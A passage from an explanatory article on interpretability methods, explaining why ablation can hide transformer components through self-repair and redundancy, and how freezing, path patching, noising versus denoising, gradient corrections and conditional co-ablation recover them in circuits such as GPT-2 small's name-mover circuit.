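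Another risk is measuring in the wrong place. Earlier work had traced how Pythia-70M, a very small model, continues a numbered list with "4" after "1", "2" and "3". The resulting circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the target instead of the output, and found a chain of earlier features for individual numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences. The original circuit had left out parts of this chain, so it did not show how the model recognises a list. An experimenter who measures only the output can conclude that a component does nothing when a later component uses its result.

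The choice of prompts matters because a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. A head that adds 1 logit on 2% of tokens and nothing elsewhere has an average effect of 0.02 logits, which an experimenter could easily take for zero.

Ablation can also miss a neuron's effect when the prompts are too narrow. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a third predict country names. On prompts about geopolitics, the first two are always active together, so ablating one can have little effect because the other still supports the third. Prompts that contain only one kind of term would separate their effects.

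Finally, the experimenter may ablate a single unit when many units carry the feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a transformer whose feed-forward layers, the counterpart of MLP layers, use explicit logical operations. One unit separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy rather than irrelevance, since training spreads each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction from the activations, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

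Yavuz's other experiment shows that several neurons may have to be changed together before a model's answer changes. It uses a Lion King riddle whose answer is "Scar". Copying in activations from a simpler question about the film's main character can push the model towards "Simba". Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each model and tried all 4,096 subsets. The smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. A researcher who tested the 12 neurons one at a time and recorded only whether the answer flipped would have obtained 12 null results in every model. The logit margin fell gradually as the subsets grew, so it showed an effect before the answer flipped.

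Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still read information about a task from a population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones. If researchers find no mechanism in single neurons, it may still exist but not be organised by neuron.

### The defence from partial repair

Ablation has a good record despite all this because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, circuit analysis only needs to sort components into important and unimportant ones, not measure the exact size of each effect. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in the measured effects will leave the same components at the top.

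Suppose two heads contribute 2 and 1.5 logits and a hundred others contribute 0.02 each. If the network restores 70% of every loss, ablation measures effects of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.006. These measurements are too small, but the two important heads still stand out. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated ablation still gets some signal because the network restores less than 100% of the loss.

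The argument weakens when repair is uneven, and measurements show that it is very uneven. A head that contributes 0.8 with 90% repair has a measured effect of 0.08, while one that contributes 0.3 with no repair has a measured effect of 0.3, so ablation ranks the smaller contributor higher. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline components can be misclassified for this reason. They also accept that repair can be complete or more than complete, especially on the narrow sets of prompts that circuit studies mostly use.

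The defence does strengthen null results to some extent, because it implies that full backups are rare. In the calculation with invented numbers, if only 10% of mechanisms had one, a null result would lower the belief from 50% to 17%. But a backup has to count as full here whenever the effect it leaves unrepaired is too small for the experiment to detect. The share of mechanisms with full backups therefore depends on the experiment's sensitivity as well as on the network, and we can't assume the same small share for a study with few prompts and a coarse measure as we might for a precise one.

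The defence is also much stronger for discovery than for claims of absence. A researcher looking for a circuit starts from a behaviour that certainly happens, so some components must produce it. If ablation misses an important component, the circuit will often fail to reproduce the behaviour, or will respond to further ablations differently from the full model. In the original study of the Mary-and-John task, such discrepancies showed that the 26 heads were probably not the complete circuit. A researcher who reports that a mechanism is absent has no such check, because the model behaves as it did before the ablation and there is no discrepancy to investigate.

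Missing a component matters more when claiming that a network lacks a mechanism than when searching for its main components. A search that finds nine of the ten main components is still useful, and the tenth can be added later. But if the tenth is the mechanism in question, the claim that the network lacks it is false.

Ablation's misses are probably not random. Mueller argues that missing a few components is not always acceptable, even though the number of possible combinations is so large, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. Ablation would then systematically hide those kinds. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the more important a component is, the more likely it is that ablating it will cause little visible damage. If they are right, the mechanisms a network needs most are among those for which a null result is the weakest evidence.

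## Freezing later components and patching in both directions

After an ordinary ablation, every later component can respond, so the measured effect combines the ablated component's contribution with the rest of the network's reaction. Some experimental designs prevent this reaction, and others test the component in a run where its backups lack the information they need. Both kinds change one component at a time, which keeps the number of runs manageable.

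### Freezing everything after the component

To freeze the later components, an experimenter runs the undamaged model and saves every component's output, along with the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. The experimenter then runs the model again, ablating one component and overwriting everything after it with the saved values. Nothing later can compensate, so the score falls by exactly the direct effect the component lost.

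Rushing and Nanda added a run in which the later heads and MLPs stay frozen but the final normalisation can respond. Comparing the runs shows where the repair comes from. In the earlier example, a head supplies 0.5 of a score of 10, and the normalisation enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%, which restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

| Free to respond | Score after the ablation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.50 |
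| The final normalisation | 9.69 |
| Everything | 9.80 |

In this invented example, the normalisation restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5, and the later heads and MLPs restore another 0.11.

Freezing a later component at its normal output reveals the effect of ablating an earlier one when the later component would otherwise hide it. In the preemption network, ablating A has an effect once B is frozen. In the cancellation network, with B frozen at −1, ablating A lowers the score from 0 to −1. A has a direct effect of 1 in both networks, and only B's saved output distinguishes them.

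Freezing does not help with overdetermination, and it misses any component that acts through later ones, such as the heads that detect the repeated "John". A null result from a frozen run therefore rules out only a direct contribution.

### Path patching

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, leaves one chosen route through the network open. For the name movers, that route ran from one head directly to the logits, but it can also run from a sender head to any set of receivers, such as later heads. The experimenter patches the sender, freezes the other heads as before, and saves the values the receivers would have had. The experimenter then runs the normal sentence one last time, replacing only the receivers' values with the saved ones, to measure how much the route matters.

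Because the other heads stay frozen in the first of these runs, the sender's change cannot reach the receivers through a third head. With the name movers as receivers, the procedure can show that an earlier head matters because it influences them, even if it has almost no direct effect on the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the idea to any set of paths through a network.

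Path patching does not fully remove self-repair. In the last run, the components after the receivers can still respond, so a backup in a later layer can compensate for a disturbed name mover. When the receiver is the final residual stream, only the normalisation can still compensate.

The experimenter must also choose which routes to test, because there are too many to test them all. A signal from a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can skip each of the eleven later layers or pass through one of its twelve heads. That makes 13 options per layer and about 1.8 trillion routes, even without counting the MLPs. Negative results on a few routes don't rule out effects through the others.

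Rushing and Nanda also recommend path patching, freezing the normalisation and avoiding zero ablation to keep the network closer to states that real inputs produce.

### Noising and denoising

Noising and denoising both use a normal input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. Noising puts a component's value from the corrupted input into the normal run, so most resample ablations are noising. Denoising puts the component's normal value into the corrupted run. If the component matters, we expect noising to lower the score and denoising to raise it.

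Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, showed why the two directions can disagree, using the example of a component C that reads two others, A and B. In an AND circuit, C is active only if both A and B are, while in an OR circuit either is enough. The table below gives C's output in the four possible runs. It also covers a circuit that sums its inputs, which are worth 1 and 1.5.

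| Circuit | Normal run | A noised | Corrupted run | A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (A = 1, B = 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Noising A has no effect in the OR circuit because B still has its normal value and keeps C active, so noising misses components that can replace each other. Denoising A has no effect in the AND circuit because B still has its corrupted value, so denoising misses components that only work together. Both methods detect A in the sum.

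This lets researchers distinguish between the four networks from earlier that share a null result. Suppose A and B both output 0 on the corrupted input. The table shows how much the score changes in each network under three treatments of A.

| Network | A noised | A noised, B frozen | A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Preemption | 0 | −1 | +1 |
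| Cancellation | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Noising alone is the ordinary ablation, and it gives the same result everywhere. The three treatments together give a different pattern for each network.

In a real network, A might also need a third component that the corrupted input disables. Denoising A would then do nothing, and preemption would look like cancellation. The table also covers only A. In the preemption network, B outputs 0 on both the clean and corrupted inputs, so neither denoising nor noising B changes anything. Patching in either direction therefore can't find a perfectly dormant backup, although denoising can find the component it backs up.

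### Sorting connections into gates

Automated circuit discovery relies mostly on noising, so it tends to miss OR branches. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to recover them in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER is the sum in the table above. For idealised gates that connect directly to the output, they prove that noising and denoising both recover every ADDER connection, but only noising recovers every AND connection and only denoising recovers every OR connection.

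Their analysis also explains why a search for the smallest faithful circuit discards backups. Such a circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so the search drops the others. A circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must instead include all the OR connections, but it needs only one connection from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues classify the connections by building one circuit with noising and another with denoising. A connection that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER.

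The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit has 100 connections and the denoising circuit has 60, some ADDER connections will be missing from the smaller circuit, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 connections and found the least mislabelling when the circuits were about equal in size, so they assumed equal sizes throughout.

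They checked the labels on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one connection changed them about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changed them little. For ADDER gates, removing two changed them much more than removing one. The OR result is weaker evidence, because the method gives that label to connections that noising did not select, and removing most of those will have little effect.

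The labels also fit the known circuit. OR gates almost always received input from heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one of the heads that steer the name movers. AND gates usually combined input from heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head, which detects a repeated word, and a previous-token head.

To find a complete circuit, Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising within existing algorithms. Their version of ACDC adds the change in the output from noising a connection to the change from denoising it, and removes the connection only if the total is below the threshold. They tested three algorithms on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the circuits found by the combined method did noticeably more damage to the model than removing circuits of the same size found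 by noising alone, which suggests that fewer working alternatives remained.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With ACDC and 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, pairs of noising circuits differed by 21.8 ± 5.3 more connections than pairs of combined circuits. With EdgePruning, an algorithm that learns which connections to keep, the gap was 89.6 ± 27.9.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as noising circuits did, and both did better than denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But for judging whether a mechanism is absent, the alternatives missing from a circuit matter more than how well it matches the output. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on locating mechanisms in models that undergo further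 training, uses the same combination.

### The interaction term

Real components are not switches, so it helps to have a measure of how far noising and denoising disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive one from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes by which it travels. It uses the scores from four runs:

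noising effect = normal − noised

denoising effect = denoised − corrupted

interaction = normal − noised − denoised + corrupted

It follows that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For input A in the three circuits above, the formula gives these values:

| Circuit | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
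| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, behaves much like an OR input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of sentences, each pairing a normal sentence with one in which all the names were different. Denoising the head raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. If the normal score were 3.5 and the corrupted score 0, the denoised score would be 2.575 and the noised score 3.206, and the interaction would be

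3.5 − 3.206 − 2.575 + 0 = −2.281

The 3.5 and the 0 are round numbers for illustration. Any other pair would give the same interaction, because the formula uses only differences.

The interaction is between the component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. The residual stream gives every component a bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the denoising effect as the component's own effect, because it travels only through the component while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. It differs from the direct effect because later components can still respond. It also isn't obviously the truer measure, because denoising measures the component's effect when the rest of the network has corrupted input, while a claim about how the model does a task is about a network with normal input.

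#### What makes the interaction large

The interaction depends on how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how strongly the later layers curve. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later layers simply add their inputs, H is zero and so is the interaction.

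Suppose the score is the product of a component's output m and its bypass b. The corruption lowers m from 3 to 1 and b from 2 to 1. The score is 6 in the normal run, 2 with m noised, 3 with m denoised and 1 in the corrupted run, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The formula gives the same answer, 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, because m changes by 2, b changes by 1, and the mixed second derivative of mb is 1.

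This is why the choice of corrupted input matters so much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in each model by noising and by denoising, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
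| GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, all names different | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Mary-and-John, all names different | 0.15 |

When the corrupted input closely resembles the normal one, patching in either direction gives nearly the same ranking of heads. When the inputs differ more, a head's importance can depend heavily on the direction of the patch, and in GPT-2 medium the two rankings have little in common.

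Agreement between the two directions does not show that the corruption was well chosen. Swapping the two names keeps a repeated name in both versions of the sentence, so it leaves much of the machinery for detecting repetition undisturbed. When noising used this corruption, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26. When it used a corruption with all names different, one of them, head 5.5, ranked second.

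Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction in 129 small transformers built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair tested. A method could therefore score well on these models without having to handle the compensation found in trained ones.

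#### Which heads each direction misses

Noising makes the name movers and the backup heads that resemble them look less important than they are. The table gives each head's rank among all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, from most helpful to most harmful, on the Mary-and-John task with all names different.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) |
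| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) |
| 8.6 | Steers the name movers | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) |

Head 9.6, one of the three main name movers, is the most striking case. Replacing its output with the corrupted value raised the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who relied on noising alone would conclude that the head harms performance.

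The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. All four have a negative interaction, meaning that each contributes less when the rest of the network has normal input. An obvious explanation is that the name movers already perform the same function.

That explanation fails for three of the four. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the noising effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by no more than 0.02. Head 9.0 is too early in the network to respond, but the other two come after the first name movers and could have responded. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less in the normal network, but not which other components make it matter less.

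Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect the repeated name, among its top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads still leaves the others with no repetition to detect. It also lacks the name "Mary", so later heads can't copy the right answer even if the restored signal steers them correctly. Like the inputs to an AND gate, these heads can't produce the right output unless the rest of the circuit works too.

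The sign of the interaction alone does not identify a head's role. The negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score, and the induction heads both have positive interactions. The denoising effect also varied widely across sentence pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than the size of its average, so a single pair could easily be misleading.

### Gradients that allow for compensation

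Patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Attribution patching estimates the results by multiplying the difference between a component's normal and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of interpretability methods, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model.

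Estimating patching effects with gradients can miss the same components that patching misses, and sometimes more. ACDC keeps at least one branch of an OR gate, but Chen and colleagues point out that a gradient estimate can miss both, because it computes each effect with all other connections intact.

GradDrop, an early correction used by Kramár and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, reduces the false negatives that occur in attribution patching when effects cancel. Suppose a head raises the score by 0.5 directly and lowers it by 0.5 through layer 8. The two effects cancel in the gradient, so the head seems irrelevant. GradDrop recomputes the gradient once for each layer, blocking the route through that layer each time, and combines the absolute values of the results. Blocking layer 8 reveals the head's direct effect of 0.5.

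In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged, but it requires extra backward passes. It should not help with a perfectly dormant backup, because it changes only the gradients. The primary component stays active in the run, so the backup still has no influence on the score.

Edin and colleagues developed a more general correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes the gradient calculation in three places:

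- **Attention.** To keep the gradient from vanishing when two positions hold the same information, GIM computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. In the earlier example with attention scores of 2, 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 raises the third position's weight from 0.063 to 0.155, so the gradient depends more on the contrast with a position that holds different information.
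- **Normalisation.** GIM treats the divisor as a constant, so the gradient does not include the rescaling that would hide part of a component's contribution.
- **Products.** When two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, an ordinary gradient counts the input twice. If x = 3 and the network computes 4x × 5x, the result is 180, and setting x to zero removes all 180. The gradient estimate is 360. GIM divides by two.

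Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. GIM averaged 2.13 across models and tasks on a score for how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's performance, compared with 1.56 for the next best method with results on every task and 0.27 for random selection. On a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as that competing method.

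GIM's advantage over exact patching is also unclear, because the comparison covers only three combinations of model and task. Exact patching scored slightly higher for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task (2.30 against 2.24), while GIM scored much higher on the other two combinations.

The attention correction seems to account for little of the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time in a related test of how well the method identifies the input words that matter. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the attention correction, 0.45 without the product correction and 0.36 without the frozen normalisation. On some other combinations of model and dataset, removing the attention correction improved the score.

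GIM's attention correction assumes that a disturbance affects all the interacting attention scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, because GIM would overstate the small effect of a disturbance that reaches only one of two redundant positions.

### Choosing the replacement value

All these designs depend on the value that replaces the component's own. Conmy and colleagues preferred values from another input, citing the argument that zeros and averages take the network too far from activations it could actually produce. The four-run formula also requires a real corrupted input. Mean ablation inserts a vector that usually belongs to no input, so there is no matching corrupted run for calculating the interaction. However, the researcher must choose the real input, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that this choice determines the strength of the intervention.

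Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the least damaging constant, so it doesn't require choosing a particular input. The version used for *MIB* starts from the component's average output over the task's dataset and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. It runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation data stops improving. The benchmark computes one such vector for every component before searching for circuits.

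If optimal ablation does damage even with the best constant, that is strong evidence that the model needed something that varied with the input. A null result is harder to interpret, because the best constant would reproduce any steady signal that the model needs on every input. The method also leaves later components free to respond. If some constants trigger a more helpful response from a backup than others do, the search will tend to find them, because it selects for accurate predictions. Optimal ablation thus reduces the harm from misleading replacement values without reducing self-repair, and might even increase self-repair.

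### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can also make a model seem to use a mechanism that it does not use. This can happen with subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. Researchers use it because a feature may be spread across many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

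A small example shows how. Suppose a layer holds three numbers for an input x. The first, p, equals x, but later layers ignore it. The second, q, is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. The third, r, equals x and carries the information the model actually uses. The score is

score = r + 2q

An experimenter runs the model on x = 1 but patches in the value from x = 3 along the direction in which p and q rise together. Each one's share along that direction is the average of p and q, which is 0.5 when x = 1 and 1.5 when x = 3, so the patch raises both by 1. Now q is 1 and r is still 1, so the score is 1 + 2 = 3, which is what the model would produce for x = 3.

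The patch never touched r, though the experimenter might conclude from it that the model stores x in the patched direction. The patch worked because p supplied the information about x and q supplied the connection to the output, a combination that never occurs in the unpatched network. Patching p alone would leave the score at 1. So would patching q alone, because q is 0 for both inputs, and so would replacing both p and q completely. These checks can reveal the problem.

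Makelov and colleagues conclude that a researcher needs further evidence that the patched subspace is the one the model uses, not that subspace patching is unsuitable for interpretability. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They argue that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

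The reply does not rule out the problem in the example, where the patch produces the right output without changing the number that normally determines it. The dispute is mainly about which patches count as misleading and how often real patches do. When subspace patching finds an effect that ordinary ablation did not, a researcher should therefore test whether the patch revealed a mechanism hidden by a backup or created a route that the model does not use.

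## Removing several components together

Patching and freezing change one component at a time, so they cannot find a perfectly dormant backup. Joint ablation, which removes two or more components in the same run, tests for redundancy directly. If A and B can each fully replace the other, the output changes only when both are removed. Choosing which components to remove together is difficult.

### The completeness test

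Wang and colleagues required a good circuit to pass a test based on joint ablation. If an experimenter removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads in the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every head outside it with its average output. The incompleteness for a given K is

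incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and a complete circuit keeps this gap small for every possible K.

"Interpretability in the Wild" illustrates its completeness test with a model that runs two identical chains of components in parallel and gives the right answer if either chain works. A circuit that contains only the first chain matches the model perfectly. But when the whole first chain is removed from both, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still succeeds. This gap shows that the circuit is missing something, even if the experimenter doesn't know where the second chain is.

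Wang and colleagues counted a head as part of the circuit if removing it made a difference after they had removed some other set of heads. In the same example, removing one head from the first chain has no effect while the second chain works, so single ablation would reject it. Removing that head does have an effect once the second chain is gone. All 26 heads passed this test, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value. For most heads, the set to remove first was the rest of the head's own class.

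A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so "Interpretability in the Wild" chose K, the set of heads to remove, in three ways. It used ten random subsets, each class of heads in turn, and a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the full model. The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found a gap of 3.09, which shows that it is not. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation, so a researcher would probably not have thought of them.

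### The number of possible sets

Testing every set of components is possible only when the sets are very small. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating each head once, on 48 prompts, took 2.9 seconds on a single GPU. The other times in the table are estimates based on the same speed.

| Heads removed together | Number of sets | Computing time |
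|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.9 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 11 | about 9,000,000,000,000,000 | about 6 million years |

The name movers and documented backups in the Mary-and-John task together number eleven. In larger models, testing every combination becomes slow with much smaller combinations. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and testing each one once took 180 seconds. At that rate, testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year. These counts also leave out the MLP layers.

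A large search also produces false alarms. If 5% of harmless triples of attention heads seemed to have an effect by chance, a search of GPT-2 small would produce about 24,000 false alarms. An experimenter would have to retest the most damaging sets on new prompts.

### What a joint effect can mean

If components work independently, the damage from removing them together equals the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The interaction effect is the difference between the joint damage and this sum. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured both quantities for the name movers and their backups.

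| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

When experimenters remove only one group, its heads appear to work independently. The redundancy appears only when they remove both groups. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects. A joint ablation can therefore miss redundancy if it includes only one of the redundant groups.

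A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not prove that one component backs up another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 10.7, a negative name mover, raised the logit difference by 1.25. The same ablation raised it by only 0.62 when head 8.6, which steers the name movers, was already ablated. Removing both heads therefore does 0.63 more damage than the sum of their separate effects, yet neither head replaces the other.

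Components that work in a chain produce the opposite pattern. If component A matters only because component B uses its output, removing B already removes A's contribution, so removing A as well adds nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs made of one head that steers the name movers and one earlier head that helps detect the repeated name. In every pair, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

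### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids searching through sets by assuming that the researcher already knows one side of the redundancy. The method takes a primary set, such as the three name movers, and looks for components that become more important once it is gone:

1. Run the undamaged model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
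3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set, and measure how far the logits move from the ones saved in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The score for a candidate u is therefore

score(u) = size of u's effect without the primary set − size of u's effect with it

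An ablation changes the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The size of its effect is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the undamaged model gave it, averaged over the prompts. This size does not depend on which answer is right. For example, if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and an ablation lowers one logit by 1 and leaves the other alone, the size is 0.25. If it lowers both by 1, the size is 0, because the probabilities stay the same.

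The table shows what the score does with four kinds of component in an invented network.

| Candidate | Size with the primary set | Size without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component that always matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Component that acts only through the primary set | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Measurements on the undamaged model alone cannot separate the first two rows. Measurements on the damaged model alone cannot separate the first and third.

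The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared runs, and it uses no gradients. With 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, that makes 284 runs, all over the same prompts. The number of runs does not grow with the size of the primary set. On 48 prompts, the calculation took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Interactions of every order

The method also captures interactions that a search through pairs would miss. Suppose the primary set contains two components, s and t, and the candidate is u. The interaction between u and s is the joint effect of removing both, minus their separate effects. The three-way interaction is what remains of the joint effect of all three after subtracting the separate effects and the pair interactions. Then

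effect of u without s and t = effect of u alone + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where each I is an interaction.

Suppose any one of the three components s, t and u is enough to keep a score at 1. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so every individual effect and every pair interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the score by 1, and that whole effect is the three-way interaction. An experimenter who tested all 10,296 pairs of heads would miss these components. Conditional co-ablation removes s and t first and then measures the effect of removing u, which is 1.

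*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves the same identity for a primary set of any size. With three name movers, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of seven interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The two runs per candidate give only this total, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel undetected. Measuring only the interactions with one name mover takes 567 runs and finds the documented backups almost as well, so interactions with two or three name movers seem to matter little in this circuit.

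The identity holds for the changes in the logits, but the score compares only their sizes. If a head's effect reverses direction without growing, the score is zero. Head 11.2, one of the documented backups, comes close to this case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating it raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the undamaged model but lowered it by 0.24 once the name movers were removed. The head went from hindering the right answer to helping it, but its effect became smaller on this measure.

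### How well the method finds known backups

The experimenters tested the method on the eight documented backups, using the three name movers as the primary set. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the undamaged model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the undamaged model | 0.665 |
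| Ablation effect after removing the primary set | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the states before and after the removal. When the experimenters applied the best gradient method to both and subtracted the results, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

Even with a score of 0.941, a typical backup ranks below about eight of the 133 other heads. Only four of the eight documented backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top 20. The ranking is a useful shortlist for a researcher choosing which heads to examine next, but it does not identify the backups on its own.

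The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that then mattered more, which is close to what the method measures. To check whether this explained the result, the experimenters built another reference set from the undamaged model alone. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the output, and three of them were documented backups. The method scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, so the circularity does not explain the result.

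#### Removing the wrong set

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. The experimenters drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40 ± 0.13, which is below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any disturbance of similar size.

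The method works better when the primary set is too small than when it includes the wrong heads. With only one name mover in the set, the score was 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Adding the heads to the circuit

The experimenters then returned to completeness, removing the three name movers from both the circuit and the whole model and comparing how much the logit difference fell in each. For the circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups had a gap of 0.30.

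This test is much easier than the original because it uses only one K, the name movers, while a complete circuit has to pass for every K. The measure also does not identify the right heads. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal gave an even smaller gap, 0.18, although only one of the eight is a documented backup.

In another check, the experimenters removed the name movers and the eight chosen heads, then compared the logit difference with the one they got by removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average distance was 0.99. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls this a close match, but removing all eleven documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30, and random heads gave a distance of 1.24. The evidence that the method finds heads involved in repair is considerably stronger than the evidence that it reproduces the documented set.

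#### Other models and other mechanisms

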